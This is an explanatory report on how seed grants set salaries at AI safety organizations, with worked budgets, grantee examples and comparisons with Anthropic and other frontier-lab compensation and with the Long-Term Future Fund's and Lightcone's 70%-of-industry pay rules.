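# Salaries in the Seed Budgets of AI Safety Organizations Compared with Frontier-Lab Pay

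## How a first grant becomes salaries

AI safety organizations are research groups, policy institutes and training programs that work to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They hire from much the same pool of people as the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Labs pay their staff out of investment and revenue, but a new safety organization usually has neither. It starts on a seed grant, its first substantial grant, which usually has to cover about a year. The salaries of the founders and first employees depend on the size of the grant, how many people it pays, and how long it has to last.

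### Founders and funders

Some founders are engineers or researchers changing fields. Sean Peters had been a software engineer and team lead for twelve years, in fields including radio astronomy and cancer research, before he set up Lyptus Research in Sydney. The two founders of Coordinal Research, which aims to automate safety research, formed their team in an incubator run by Catalyze Impact. The incubator's London round in winter 2024/25 took in eleven young organizations. David Krueger was already a professor of AI when he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

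Funders also seek out founders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, practices what it calls active grantmaking, in which its staff work out which organization is missing, headhunt a founder and persuade that person to take the money. In September 2026 it issued *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders that offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful one. Many of the people it has in mind already hold very well-paid jobs. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it singles out the staff of frontier AI companies as people who could often do more good by starting their own projects.

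First grants vary in size by a factor of a hundred or more. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where donors fund projects in public, gives these terms as of November 2026:

| Program | Size of grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | typically $10,000–$150,000 | none stated |
| BlueDot Impact, seed grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 6–12 months |
| Halcyon Futures, nonprofit seed grants | up to $3 million | none stated |
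| Coefficient Giving, pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months |
| Coefficient Giving, seed | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months |

Coefficient Giving uses "seed" for its second tier of grants. Its pre-seed grants are seed grants in the ordinary sense, since they fund a first year. Manifund's regrants, which individual experts make from budgets donors entrust to them, are smaller than most pre-seed grants. Regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million in the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average was roughly $14,000, or a month or two of one person's pay.

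### What it costs to employ someone

The salary line of a grant budget pays staff, including the founders. It tends to be the largest line in a new safety organization's budget, because there is little else to buy at the start. Evitable, for instance, named its early employees' salaries as its main initial expense, alongside set-up costs such as legal work and software. Charities that deliver goods or medical care divide their budgets differently. GiveWell's *Spiro* (2025) sets out the $469,807 budget of a tuberculosis charity, which allotted 22% to personnel and 42% to a single program to expand treatment (some of which may also have paid people).

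On top of salaries, employers pay on-costs such as payroll tax, insurance and pension contributions, which vary by country and by how generous the benefits are. Grantees who work alone, without an employer, have to pay these costs themselves. For that reason, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that funded many such people, estimated that self-employed pay should be 20–40% higher.

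Companies often pay staff partly in equity, which a nonprofit cannot offer. Equity means shares, or rights to shares, which staff usually earn over several years, a process called vesting. Total compensation means salary, bonus, benefits and the value of equity for one year. A share is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. A nonprofit has no owners who could hold such a claim. It must spend any surplus on its purpose, and if it closes, what is left goes to another charitable use. A start-up with little money can pay its first engineers low salaries and make up the difference in shares, but a nonprofit has to fund everything it offers in cash from the grant.

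Founders who want equity can set up a company instead, and some do so with philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the funder will consider public-benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a social purpose, though it expects them to take more time and effort than nonprofits. Coordinal planned to be a nonprofit but became a company. Its co-founder Ronak Mehta reported on Manifund that the company had signed a SAFE, a contract that gives an investor a right to future shares, for everything donors had contributed through the platform. If someone buys the company, Manifund will pass the proceeds to those donors' accounts.

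### A $600,000 grant, worked through

Suppose a new nonprofit receives $600,000 for one year. It sets aside 20%, or $120,000, for compute, office space and other costs, which leaves $480,000 for staff. If on-costs add 20% to salaries, each dollar of salary costs the organization $1.20, so it can pay $480,000 ÷ 1.2 = $400,000 in salaries.

That sum pays four people $100,000 each for a year, or two people $200,000 each. At $500,000 a year, used here to represent a well-paid job at a frontier lab, it would pay one person for about nine and a half months, with no other staff. The example holds other costs at $120,000 regardless of headcount, although four researchers will probably need more compute and more desks than two.

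The second choice is how long the grant should last. Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it holds. With four people on $100,000 each, this organization spends $50,000 a month and has a runway of twelve months. It needs to apply for more money well before the twelve months end, because funders can take months to decide. The Transformative AI Fund says it responds in six to eight weeks, but warned applicants in the autumn of 2026 that it was running slower than usual. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors allocate grants together, stopped taking applications for its first round in August 2026, expected recommendations in late October, and had published no results by 1 November. A careful founder would therefore apply by the eighth or ninth month, with less than a full year's work to show, or make the first grant last longer.

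Stretching the grant to eighteen months lowers everyone's pay by a third if the other costs stay at $120,000 in total. But those costs may rise, because rent and cloud bills arrive monthly. At $10,000 a month, they reach $180,000 over eighteen months, which leaves $420,000 for people, including $350,000 for salaries. The table gives the annual salary per person in each case.

| Staff | 12 months | 18 months, other costs fixed at $120,000 | 18 months, other costs $10,000 a month |
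|---|---|---|---|
| Four | $100,000 | $66,700 | $58,300 |
| Two | $200,000 | $133,300 | $116,700 |
| One | $400,000 | $266,700 | $233,300 |

A founder who insists on $100,000 salaries for eighteen months has to hire fewer people. In the middle case, the grant covers two full-time staff and a third at two-thirds time. Coefficient Giving eases this problem by letting its grantees apply for more money whenever the work is going well, as early as three months in. A founder who counts on this extra money can pay more from the start, but risks being turned down.

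### First budgets in practice

In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, granted $195,000 for the first year of a new organization in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The public entry gives only the total. With the proportions of the invented budget, $39,000 would go to other costs and $156,000 to people. Salaries would make up $130,000 of that, enough for one person at that rate or two at $65,000 each. A month later the same fund approved $220,000 for a year's work by a single established researcher, Alexander Turner. That was $25,000 more than the whole organization received, though Turner's stipend also had to cover costs an employer would normally carry.

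The recipient was Jessica Rumbelow, who held a doctorate from the University of St Andrews. The grant summary, *Jessica Rumbelow*, describes a plan to automate interpretability methods and develop commercial applications that would pay for the long-term research. The plan led to a company, Leap Labs, which introduced itself as "an AI startup". It also received a philanthropic grant of $230,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research*. So the first-year grant did not permanently limit the founder to nonprofit pay.

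A more detailed budget comes from Sydney. By April 2026 Lyptus had spent two earlier grants totaling $73,000, mostly on a study that measured AI models' hacking skills against those of human professionals, and it had no money left. Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* asked for $100,000 to keep three people at work for two months while the group registered as a charity and planned larger applications:

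| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three staff for two months, with pension and workers' compensation | $50,000 |
| Back pay for the founder, February to mid-April | $20,000 |
| Buffer | $10,000 |
| Access to AI models | $5,000 |
| Travel | $5,000 |
| Fee to a fiscal sponsor (a charity that holds the grant for the group) | $5,000 |
| Cloud computing | $3,000 |
| Software | $2,000 |

Pay therefore made up 70% of the request. The staff line averages $8,333 per person per month, or $100,000 a year, including on-costs. Australian employers must add a 12% pension contribution, so the average salary was a little under $90,000. Lyptus based its salaries on the pay bands of the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, rather than on any company's. It listed no separate salary for Peters, the founder. The back pay comes to $8,000 a month, close to the staff average, but Lyptus called it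 a "shortfall" in the budget, so it may have covered only part of what Peters was owed.

Joel Becker, the regrantor who had made both earlier grants, thought the request was too small. He regretted that Peters had used personal savings to finish the study, complained of a "streak of under-asking for funding", and recommended the full $100,000 and then another $50,000. Prompted to think bigger, Peters drafted two six-month budgets. The first, for $300,000, included $100,000 for cybersecurity salaries and $60,000 for salary and compute on an interpretability project. The second was labeled $600,000, though its items add up to $560,000. It raised the cybersecurity salaries to $160,000, enough for one more senior researcher at about $120,000 a year including on-costs, and put $150,000 each into access to AI models and outside experts.

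Salaries take a smaller share of these larger plans. Even if the whole interpretability line went on salaries, they would make up 53% of the first budget and 39% of the second. Testing AI systems against professional hackers adds a large expense. Peters estimated that a typical engagement with two hackers costs around $30,000 a week, enough to employ a Lyptus researcher for three and a half months. Salaries dominate a small first grant partly because the organization cannot yet afford anything else. As an experimental group grows, it may have to divide its money between staff, compute and contractors.

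Coordinal had that conflict from the beginning. Its 2025 appeal on Manifund assigned the minimum funding mainly to compute, at roughly $100 per research task. Only the higher target would have paid salaries, for six months. The founders were living on their savings, and the appeal named no salary for either. Coordinal later raised $125,000 as a company. It needed more than half of that for compute and contractors, and the rest could not pay two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for longer than six months. Half of $125,000, split between two people over six months, is an annual rate of $62,500 each, before on-costs.

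Founding teams also close the gap by working without pay. In February 2026, Jessica Pu Wang of Safe AI Germany, which is building a national network for people entering the field, announced on Manifund that its designated tech lead would start as a volunteer, and removed the position's pay from the basic budget. Such a budget understates what the organization costs to run, and the organization has to fund the missing salary when the volunteer needs an income or has to be replaced.

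### Three pay policies

AI safety organizations and their funders have three main ways of deciding what a job should pay. Fixed-discount pay is a stated share, such as 70%, of private-sector pay for comparable work. Needs-based pay starts from what a person needs for a modest, sustainable life, regardless of the market rate. Near-lab pay is meant to compete with the cash salary at a frontier lab, but not with the equity.

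## How large the pay gap with frontier labs is

Lab employees earn cash and equity, and the equity can be counted at its value when the company grants it or at its value years later. The two figures can be far apart, as they are for Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reported that each took a salary of $654,167 in 2025. They also received stock and options valued at about $13 million combined in Anthropic's share-offering documents. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put their accumulated stakes at about $19.9 billion each when the company went public in November 2026.

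Founders' earnings are a poor guide to what other lab staff earn, but those staff also have a salary, a yearly equity award and accumulated equity. The gap with a nonprofit salary can be almost any size, depending on which of these the comparison includes.

### What Anthropic spends on its staff

Companies that list their shares on the stock market have to publish detailed accounts. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees, or $106,920 per person per month, as Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported from the updated prospectus. The breakdown comes from a Chinese news report on the same filing, IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). Equity accounted for about $1.1 billion. The rest went on wages, bonuses, benefits and the payroll tax that employers owe. With 5,300 employees, that gives the following annual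 rates:

| | Third quarter of 2026 | Per person, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $1.1 billion | $830,000 |
| Wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax | $0.6 billion | $450,000 |
| Total | $1.7 billion | $1.28 million |

The $450,000 figure is Anthropic's average cost per employee, covering everyone from researchers to salespeople. It includes on-costs, which employees don't receive as pay. If on-costs were 20% of salary, as in the worked example of a $600,000 grant, $450,000 would correspond to about $375,000 in salary and bonus before income tax.

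Both totals are round numbers, so the non-equity figure could lie anywhere between about $420,000 and $500,000. The reported $107,000 a month is also probably too low, because it is based on headcount at the end of the quarter. That headcount includes people who joined in September and drew at most a month's pay. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If the company grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 4,700 employees during the quarter, which would put the non-equity cost at about $510,000 a year per employee and the total at about $1.45 million.

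The $830,000 equity figure is a reasonable measure of what Anthropic gave its staff for a year's work, but a poor measure of what they ended up with. Under standard accounting rules, a company estimates an award's value when it makes the award and spreads that cost over the vesting period, so the figure excludes later rises in the share price. It may also leave out some equity, because companies generally wait until they go public to record the cost of awards that depend on going public.

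Even on this conservative measure, equity makes up most of Anthropic's personnel expenses and most of their growth. EconoTimes reported that these expenses reached $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. Equity compensation rose by $1.9 billion and cash compensation by $510 million. Anthropic attributed both increases to hiring.

An older set of accounts gives a finer breakdown, for a much smaller group. In the autumn of 2025, City AM's *Anthropic* reported on the company's UK arm, whose annual staff costs averaged almost £560,000 per person:

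| UK staff costs | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages | £12.3 million |
| Share-based payments | £9.6 million |
| Social security | £1.6 million |
| Pensions | £0.4 million |

The total implies about 43 employees with average wages of around £286,000. Social security and pensions added 16% to wages, close to the 20% assumed above. Equity made up 40% of the cost, compared with 65% for the whole company in the third quarter of 2026.

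Anthropic also spends heavily on matching its employees' donations to charity. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the charge at about $2 billion for the third quarter. That is more than the $1.7 billion personnel bill, so the bill cannot include it. Matching makes a lab job more attractive to people who plan to give away much of their pay, as many people drawn to AI safety do, and the salary comparison does not include this benefit.

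### Salaries for safety roles

Postings for safety roles are a better guide than company averages to what a safety researcher could earn at a frontier lab. In March 2026, Anthropic's posting for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco, plus equity and benefits. The job involves running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful AI systems, which many safety nonprofits also do.

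Other versions of the posting list different pay. An undated one from Anthropic gives base pay of $315,000 to $340,000. An older one, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, in circulation by April 2024, gives $280,000 to $600,000. In June 2026 the job site Fast AI Jobs listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) at a flat $350,000. A careful comparison would use about $350,000 for a typical hire, since few people start at the top of a range. The $500,000 in the grant example represents a senior hire's salary.

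Safety researchers at Anthropic do not seem to earn less than their colleagues in other roles. Fortune (2026) found the company offering staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, a little less than the March range for alignment research. Anthropic also pays above the wider market. Fast AI Jobs calculated a median of $300,000 from 89 research engineer salaries ranging from $125,840 to $500,000.

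Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, puts the pay of most frontier-lab researchers at around a million dollars a year. The essay bases this on figures for mid-level OpenAI researchers from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report what they earn. It calls these "million-dollar salaries", but Levels.fyi totals normally include equity and bonus. They are therefore best compared with the $1.28 million average at Anthropic, although that figure is an employer's cost and covers other occupations. The two numbers are close enough to suggest that total pay of about a million dollars is ordinary for a researcher at either lab.

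### The $43.9 million average

When Anthropic went public, many reports gave a far larger figure for its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) sets out the calculation. Staff held options to buy about 1.77 billion shares at a price fixed in advance. They also held about 1.03 billion restricted stock units (RSUs), each a promise of a share to someone who stays long enough. At the $83 share price Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November, the 2.8 billion shares were worth about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

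That sum had built up over as much as five years, and much of it came from the rise in Anthropic's value. Sacra records a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, and the public offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic had granted one employee $400,000 of shares at the March 2025 valuation and another the same amount at the May 2026 valuation, both would have received the same pay for a year's work, counting pay as what the employer gave them. But by the offering, the earlier grant would be worth up to $9.8 million and the later one up to $620,000. The true figures are lower because Anthropic has since issued new shares, so each old share is now a smaller part of the company.

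The average of $43.9 million is unlikely to be typical, because at least 82% of the staff joined after the end of 2024 and many of them missed most of the rise. Fore cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. Those 400 are under 8% of the staff but together hold at least $40 billion, and probably a good deal more, since $100 million is the minimum for this group. The prospectus gives no breakdown by employee, so nobody outside the company can calculate the median, but it is probably well below the average.

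The average also excludes the cost of turning awards into money. Employees have to pay an average of $2.91 per share to exercise their options, which comes to about $5.2 billion, or roughly $1 million per employee, and they lose much more to tax. The RSUs, worth $85 billion of the total, had not yet vested, and employees who leave normally forfeit unvested shares. Employees also cannot sell all their vested shares at once. Fore reported that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company announced its 2026 earnings.

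Other omissions make the estimate too low. The calculation covers outstanding options and RSUs, so it leaves out shares that employees already own outright and any they have sold. In February 2026, Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, according to Sacra. Many long-serving staff could therefore turn some equity into cash months before the company went public.

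Even an employee with a twentieth of the average $43.9 million holding would have about $2.2 million before costs and tax, more than a decade of pay at most safety nonprofits. But a lab offers a new recruit cash and a new grant of shares at today's price, and those shares could rise or fall in value. The average holding is therefore not what a recruit would give up today by choosing a nonprofit.

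### What safety nonprofits pay

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, collected pay data for many nonprofits while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. He took the 2019 to 2023 figures from the news organization ProPublica's database of Form 990s, the public annual tax returns on which US nonprofits disclose the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff. The data cover AI safety organizations and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and provides much of the funding for AI safety.

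Pay in 2023 was most commonly about $178,000. Kidd found that the data roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which most salaries cluster at the lower end and a few are much higher. The most common value, or mode, is therefore below the median, which is below the mean. If σ measures how widely salaries spread, the median is the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), and the mean is the mode multiplied by e^(1.5σ²). For example, if σ were 0.4, a moderate spread assumed here for illustration, the median would be about $209,000 and the mean about $226,000. Half the people in the data therefore probably earned noticeably more than $178,000.

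The data leave out many lower-paid staff, such as junior researchers and operations staff, because Form 990 lists only officers, directors, trustees, key employees and the best-paid staff who earn over $100,000. Kidd thought this made little difference to the yearly medians because the data fitted the curve well. The good fit is somewhat reassuring about the shape of the data, but the form omits most salaries under $100,000, so it can't be used to count them.

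Kidd's data exclude OpenAI's nonprofit, whose best-paid staff work for its company, but include the nonprofit staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), even though its highest earners probably work for a separate company. A grantmaker's salaries may not reflect what its grantees can pay. Even among research groups, Kidd found that organizations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, paid different amounts for equivalent roles. Kidd suspected this was mainly due to differences in funding.

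For a seed-funded organization, the most important omission is other seed-funded groups. A nonprofit in its first year has usually not yet filed a US tax return, a group under a fiscal sponsor does not file its own, and a group outside the United States, such as Lyptus in Sydney, may never file one. Lyptus's average salary is a little under $90,000, half of Kidd's most common figure. The two founders of Coordinal could have paid themselves even less, about $62,500 a year each.

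Established organizations also differ widely in how they set pay. METR, which evaluates frontier models, tries to pay close to lab salaries in cash, while AIM, an incubator that starts new charities, considers what its founders need to live on. The Form 990 data are also three years older than the Anthropic figures. If nonprofit pay has risen by 5% a year since 2023, $178,000 would now be about $206,000, still far below the $350,000 minimum of Anthropic's March range.

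### Why labs pay some researchers so much

Pay varies even more within AI research than between nonprofits and labs. Epoch AI estimates that annual compensation runs from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at frontier labs. Kabir mentions that Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and that the researcher left after a year.

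The essay argues that the best researchers need not be many times better than the rest to earn far more. It draws on the economist Sherwin Rosen, who called the mechanism the "superstar effect". Small differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker workers cannot do the job of one stronger one. A popular singer, for example, can reach any number of listeners at once, and two concerts by a second-choice singer do not make up for missing the favorite. A plumber, by contrast, can only be in one house at a time. US labor statistics fit this pattern. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, while truck drivers at the same percentile earn 1.4 times theirs.

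Frontier labs sell to a huge market, so a slightly better researcher can be worth a lot to them. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, so a researcher whose better judgment raised it by a tenth of one percent would have brought in $33 million. Labs also can't easily make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them, because, as Epoch AI points out, they have limited computing power and can run only so many large experiments. If a lab can run ten, a very good researcher might learn something useful from two of them and an exceptional one from three. A second very good researcher would add little, because both would learn from the same two experiments, so the lab will pay heavily for the exceptional one.

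Competition between labs pushes pay up further. If the first company to automate large parts of human work stands to earn trillions of dollars, even a slightly better chance of being first is worth a great deal. Labs can also afford higher pay. According to IT之家, personnel costs were 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a 10% raise for everyone would cost it about 1.5% of revenue. Pay was 70% of the budget in Lyptus's request, so the same raise would take 7% of that budget.

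Superstar pay has other possible causes. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and many manage teams. The labs may also overestimate how much researcher quality matters. The essay's author knows of no good way to measure that quality, so it is hard to say how much of the gap each cause explains. The argument also applies best to the top of the market. Most lab researchers are not superstars, and their pay of about a million dollars a year probably results more from rich companies competing for a limited number of trained people.

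If the superstar account is even partly right, a tenfold difference in pay does not imply a tenfold difference in ability, and a nonprofit may be able to hire someone nearly as good for far less. The account gives less support to hiring more people at lower pay. Where a project depends on choosing the right few experiments, two researchers on $200,000 each could achieve more than four on $100,000 each. The nonprofit is also at a disadvantage because it cannot collect the value of better work. If its findings make a widely used model safer, the public and the lab that runs the model benefit, but the nonprofit's income stays the same unless a funder notices.

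### The gap by kind of pay

Labs pay roughly two to six times as much cash as nonprofits, depending on the nonprofit's age and the job's seniority. With equity included, Anthropic's average pay is about thirteen times that of a young group like Lyptus. The organization with the $600,000 grant has $480,000 for staff, which would cover one average Anthropic employee's cash pay for almost thirteen months, or four and a half months if equity is included.

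| Kind of pay | Frontier lab | Safety nonprofit | Lab as a multiple of nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary, against US nonprofits | $350,000–$500,000 (Anthropic alignment research, San Francisco, advertised March 2026) | $178,000 (most common pay of leaders and best-paid staff, 2023; may include more than base salary) | 2.0–2.8 |
| Base salary, against a young organization | $350,000–$500,000 (as above) | just under $90,000 (Lyptus, Australia, average in April 2026 budget) | about 4–5.6 |
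| Employer's cost without equity, per year | $450,000 (Anthropic, all staff, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate) | $100,000 (Lyptus, 2026) | 4.5 |
| Equity, per year | $830,000 (Anthropic, accounting cost, same quarter and staff) | none | no ratio |
| Employer's cost with equity, per year | $1.28 million (Anthropic, same quarter and staff) | $100,000 (Lyptus, 2026) | about 13 |
| Total compensation of a researcher, per year | about $1 million (OpenAI, mid-level, rough 2026 estimate) | $178,000 (US, 2023, as above) | about 5.6 |
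| Accumulated equity | $43.9 million (Anthropic, average at the November 2026 offering price, before exercise costs and tax) | none | no ratio |

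## Paying a fixed share of industry pay

A nonprofit that cannot match lab salaries can pay everyone it hires the same share of what they would earn in industry. In the two clearest examples, that share is about 70%. The Long-Term Future Fund aimed to pay researchers this share of private-sector pay for comparable work, and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses much the same rule for its own employees. Lightcone runs the online forum LessWrong, where a lot of AI safety research first appears, and a conference campus called Lighthaven.

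### How the Long-Term Future Fund set stipends

The fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the group that ran it. Many went to individuals with no employer to set their pay, so the fund's managers had to judge what a year of someone's time should cost. In 2023 Caleb Parikh, who directed EA Funds, described how they commonly did this once they had decided to support a project:

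1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they plan to do the project.
2. Compare the amount requested with 70% of that figure.
3. If the two are close, grant the request.
4. If they differ a lot, consider changing the amount in light of other factors, such as the applicant's track record.

Managers were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Parikh and the fund's chair then reviewed the grant's size. Parikh described the 70% as a heuristic, used especially for new and unproven grantees, and said managers sometimes disagreed about how much a person should get.

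Suppose a manager thinks an applicant could earn $250,000 in industry. The target is $175,000, so the manager would probably approve a request for $170,000 unchanged. If the applicant asks for $120,000, the manager might offer more but would more likely approve that figure. An applicant who asks for $240,000 should expect a cut, perhaps to around $175,000, unless they have a very strong record.

If both cases end that way, two people with the same prospects receive $120,000 and $175,000, an average of $147,500, or 59% of the benchmark. Cutting high requests more readily than raising low ones therefore pulls average pay below 70%, and people who don't know the rule or are shy about asking lose the most. Joel Becker's complaint that Lyptus kept asking for too little suggests that this happens to organizations too.

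The share also varied with the benchmark. One of the fund's managers said that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of it, while someone who could earn only $50,000 might reasonably get all of it or more. The manager also considered the quality of the research and whether the person needed the money, for instance because they had a family or lived somewhere expensive. Grantees sometimes moved up to the full market rate after a successful first grant, the manager said, but 70% remained the norm.

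A stipend is also worth less than a salary of the same size. The fund did not provide health insurance, office space or operational support. Another manager suggested adding 20–40% for self-employment, which would make a $175,000 stipend equivalent to a salary of $125,000 to $146,000. That is 50–58% of the $250,000 benchmark, unless the fund added something for these costs. An organization that offers an employee a $175,000 salary pays benefits and other employment costs separately, so its 70% is more generous than the fund's.

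### The fund's reasons

Parikh argued for 70% partly because many grantees could get jobs in finance or at large technology companies, and some could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI labs. Parikh expected smaller grants to push some of them into those jobs. Paying most of an industry salary also seemed fair to Parikh, and it let people change careers without a huge sacrifice. Paying less than the full salary saved money and discouraged "grifters", Parikh's word for people who apply mainly for the money.

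Paying 30% less buys 43% more working time, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is 1.43, provided the people who accept the lower salary are as good as those who would be hired at full pay. With the $600,000 seed grant from the earlier example, an organization has $400,000 for a year's salaries, which pays for 1.6 people at $250,000 each or about 2.3 at $175,000.

When Parikh wrote, the fund badly needed to save. In July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made. The money saved by paying one researcher $75,000 less could cover most of a year's stipend for another.

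Money is less scarce now, at least for the field as a whole. When EA Funds announced the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, it predicted that a great deal of philanthropic money would soon arrive and argued that the field has too few organizations to use it. If so, the harm from a pay discount that deters a good founder could outweigh the savings. But the new fund started with only about $1 million, enough to pay fewer than six people $175,000 each, so it has as much reason to economize as the old one did.

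Even if low pay selects for commitment, paying a fixed share of industry pay deters people who come for the money only if the fund's managers estimate industry pay well. A salary of $175,000 would put off a grifter who could earn $250,000 elsewhere, but it would attract one who could earn only $120,000 and had persuaded the fund otherwise, because it would be a 46% raise. The people the fund most wants to keep out may also be the most likely to exaggerate their prospects.

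### Does the rule still apply?

The Long-Term Future Fund no longer exists, so it cannot apply the 70% test. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that the fund's managers would oversee the spending of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and that the rest would go to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons does not require the evaluators who recommend grants to follow a set rubric, and every funder keeps full control of its own money. A former LTFF manager can therefore keep using the test there but cannot make anyone else use it.

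EA Funds has announced typical grant sizes for the Transformative AI Fund but no formula for pay. Parikh advises the new fund, so the earlier approach to pay may carry over. The fund has promised quarterly reports with examples of what it funded and why, starting before the end of 2026. These may give applicants a better idea of what salaries it considers reasonable. Until then, an applicant can cite the 70% rule as a precedent, but not as the new fund's policy.

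It is unclear whether the rule ever applied to organizations' budgets. Parikh described it for personal stipends and gave no method for a salary line covering several employees. A manager could easily have applied the same test to a founder's salary, and the fund financed new organizations, including Jessica Rumbelow's. But the public entry for that grant doesn't show whether anyone compared the grant's salaries with industry pay.

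In 2023, a reader asked the fund how it would treat a company founder who draws pay from a grant and also owns shares that the funded work makes more valuable. Such a founder could take 70% of an industry salary and still gain more overall than someone in an ordinary industry job. The published procedure did not cover this case. A funder could count the shares as part of the founder's pay, but shares in a first-year company are very hard to value.

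### Academic pay as an alternative benchmark

One reader in the same discussion raised a more basic objection. Most of the fund's individual grantees were doing academic-style research, so the reader asked why the fund shouldn't pay them what they would earn at a university. The reader pointed to the University of California's salary scale, which is well below what technology companies pay.

One reply was that much of professors' compensation is non-monetary, such as prestige, tenure and graduate students. The fund could offer none of these, so it had to compensate with cash, as a company does. Others doubted that the university's pay scale was a good guide to what computer scientists earn, because it covers ten campuses, most of them in cheaper places than Berkeley. A quick search of public records found one Berkeley computer science professor earning more than $300,000 and another, apparently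 in their second year, earning $150,000. Many universities also let professors earn extra as consultants.

The reply applies better to professors than to the people the fund usually supported, who by one participant's estimate were mostly at the level of graduate students, postdocs and early-career professors. A postdoc has no tenure and earns around $50,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, less than a third of the $175,000 in the example. Postdocs accept these terms partly because the job may lead to a professorship. A year on a safety grant does not normally lead to a professorship, but it can lead to a much better-paid job at a lab.

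The best benchmark is probably the pay for the job a person would take if the grant fell through. For a software engineer leaving a technology company, that is an industry job. For a new PhD who would otherwise start a postdoc, 70% of industry pay could be a large raise, and a funder short of money could reasonably offer less. But funders have to take applicants' word for what they would do without the grant, whereas a manager can look up industry pay.

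### Lightcone's version

Lightcone Infrastructure said in a 2021 job announcement that it would pay salaries competitive with industry, minus 30%. It expected pay to start at $150,000 plus healthcare and was open to paying $315,000 to someone who would make $450,000 in industry. The starting salary implies an industry salary of about $214,000 for the least experienced people it hoped to hire in the San Francisco Bay Area.

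Lightcone's founder, Oliver Habryka, was also a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, so the two policies are not independent evidence that 70% is the right share.

Readers of the announcement asked how Lightcone would work out what a senior engineer could earn. Habryka had not yet faced the problem, but suggested asking a third party for an estimate or negotiating from whatever evidence the candidate had. One reader warned that candidates asked to collect rival offers might accept one, or might not apply to Lightcone at all if they had to interview at companies they didn't want to join. Habryka was not worried about the first possibility, and had previously urged people with an offer from the team to look seriously at alternatives so that both sides could be confident in the choice.

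By late 2024 the method had become more concrete. Each of Lightcone's generalists, who move between projects such as software and events, had at least one of three kinds of evidence that they could earn about 1.4 times their current salary: a previous salary at that level, a firm offer, or an estimate from independent evaluators with industry experience. A firm offer is the best evidence because a company has agreed to pay it. A previous salary is nearly as good but goes out of date, and an evaluator's estimate is easy to get but can be wrong.

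The resulting salaries averaged around $190,000, and the median was about $160,000. The highest was roughly $300,000, for a chief technology officer who had earned over $400,000 before joining. Lightcone budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $233,000 each. Costs on top of salary therefore came to about 23% of salary, close to the 20% in the $600,000 example.

The policy drew criticism from both directions. Some readers in 2021 thought it too stingy, since effective altruism had plenty of money at the time. (The announcement also prompted *Considerations on Compensation*, an essay on whether organizations that are not short of funds should pay the market rate.) One defender compared the situation to two neighbors who want a hedge between their properties. One of them is a landscaper who normally charges $100 an hour, but the landscaper will enjoy the hedge too, so a fair price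 is probably less than $100. A critic pointed out that if many other people benefit from the hedge, they should all contribute and pay the landscaper the usual rate. The landscaper could then donate like everyone else.

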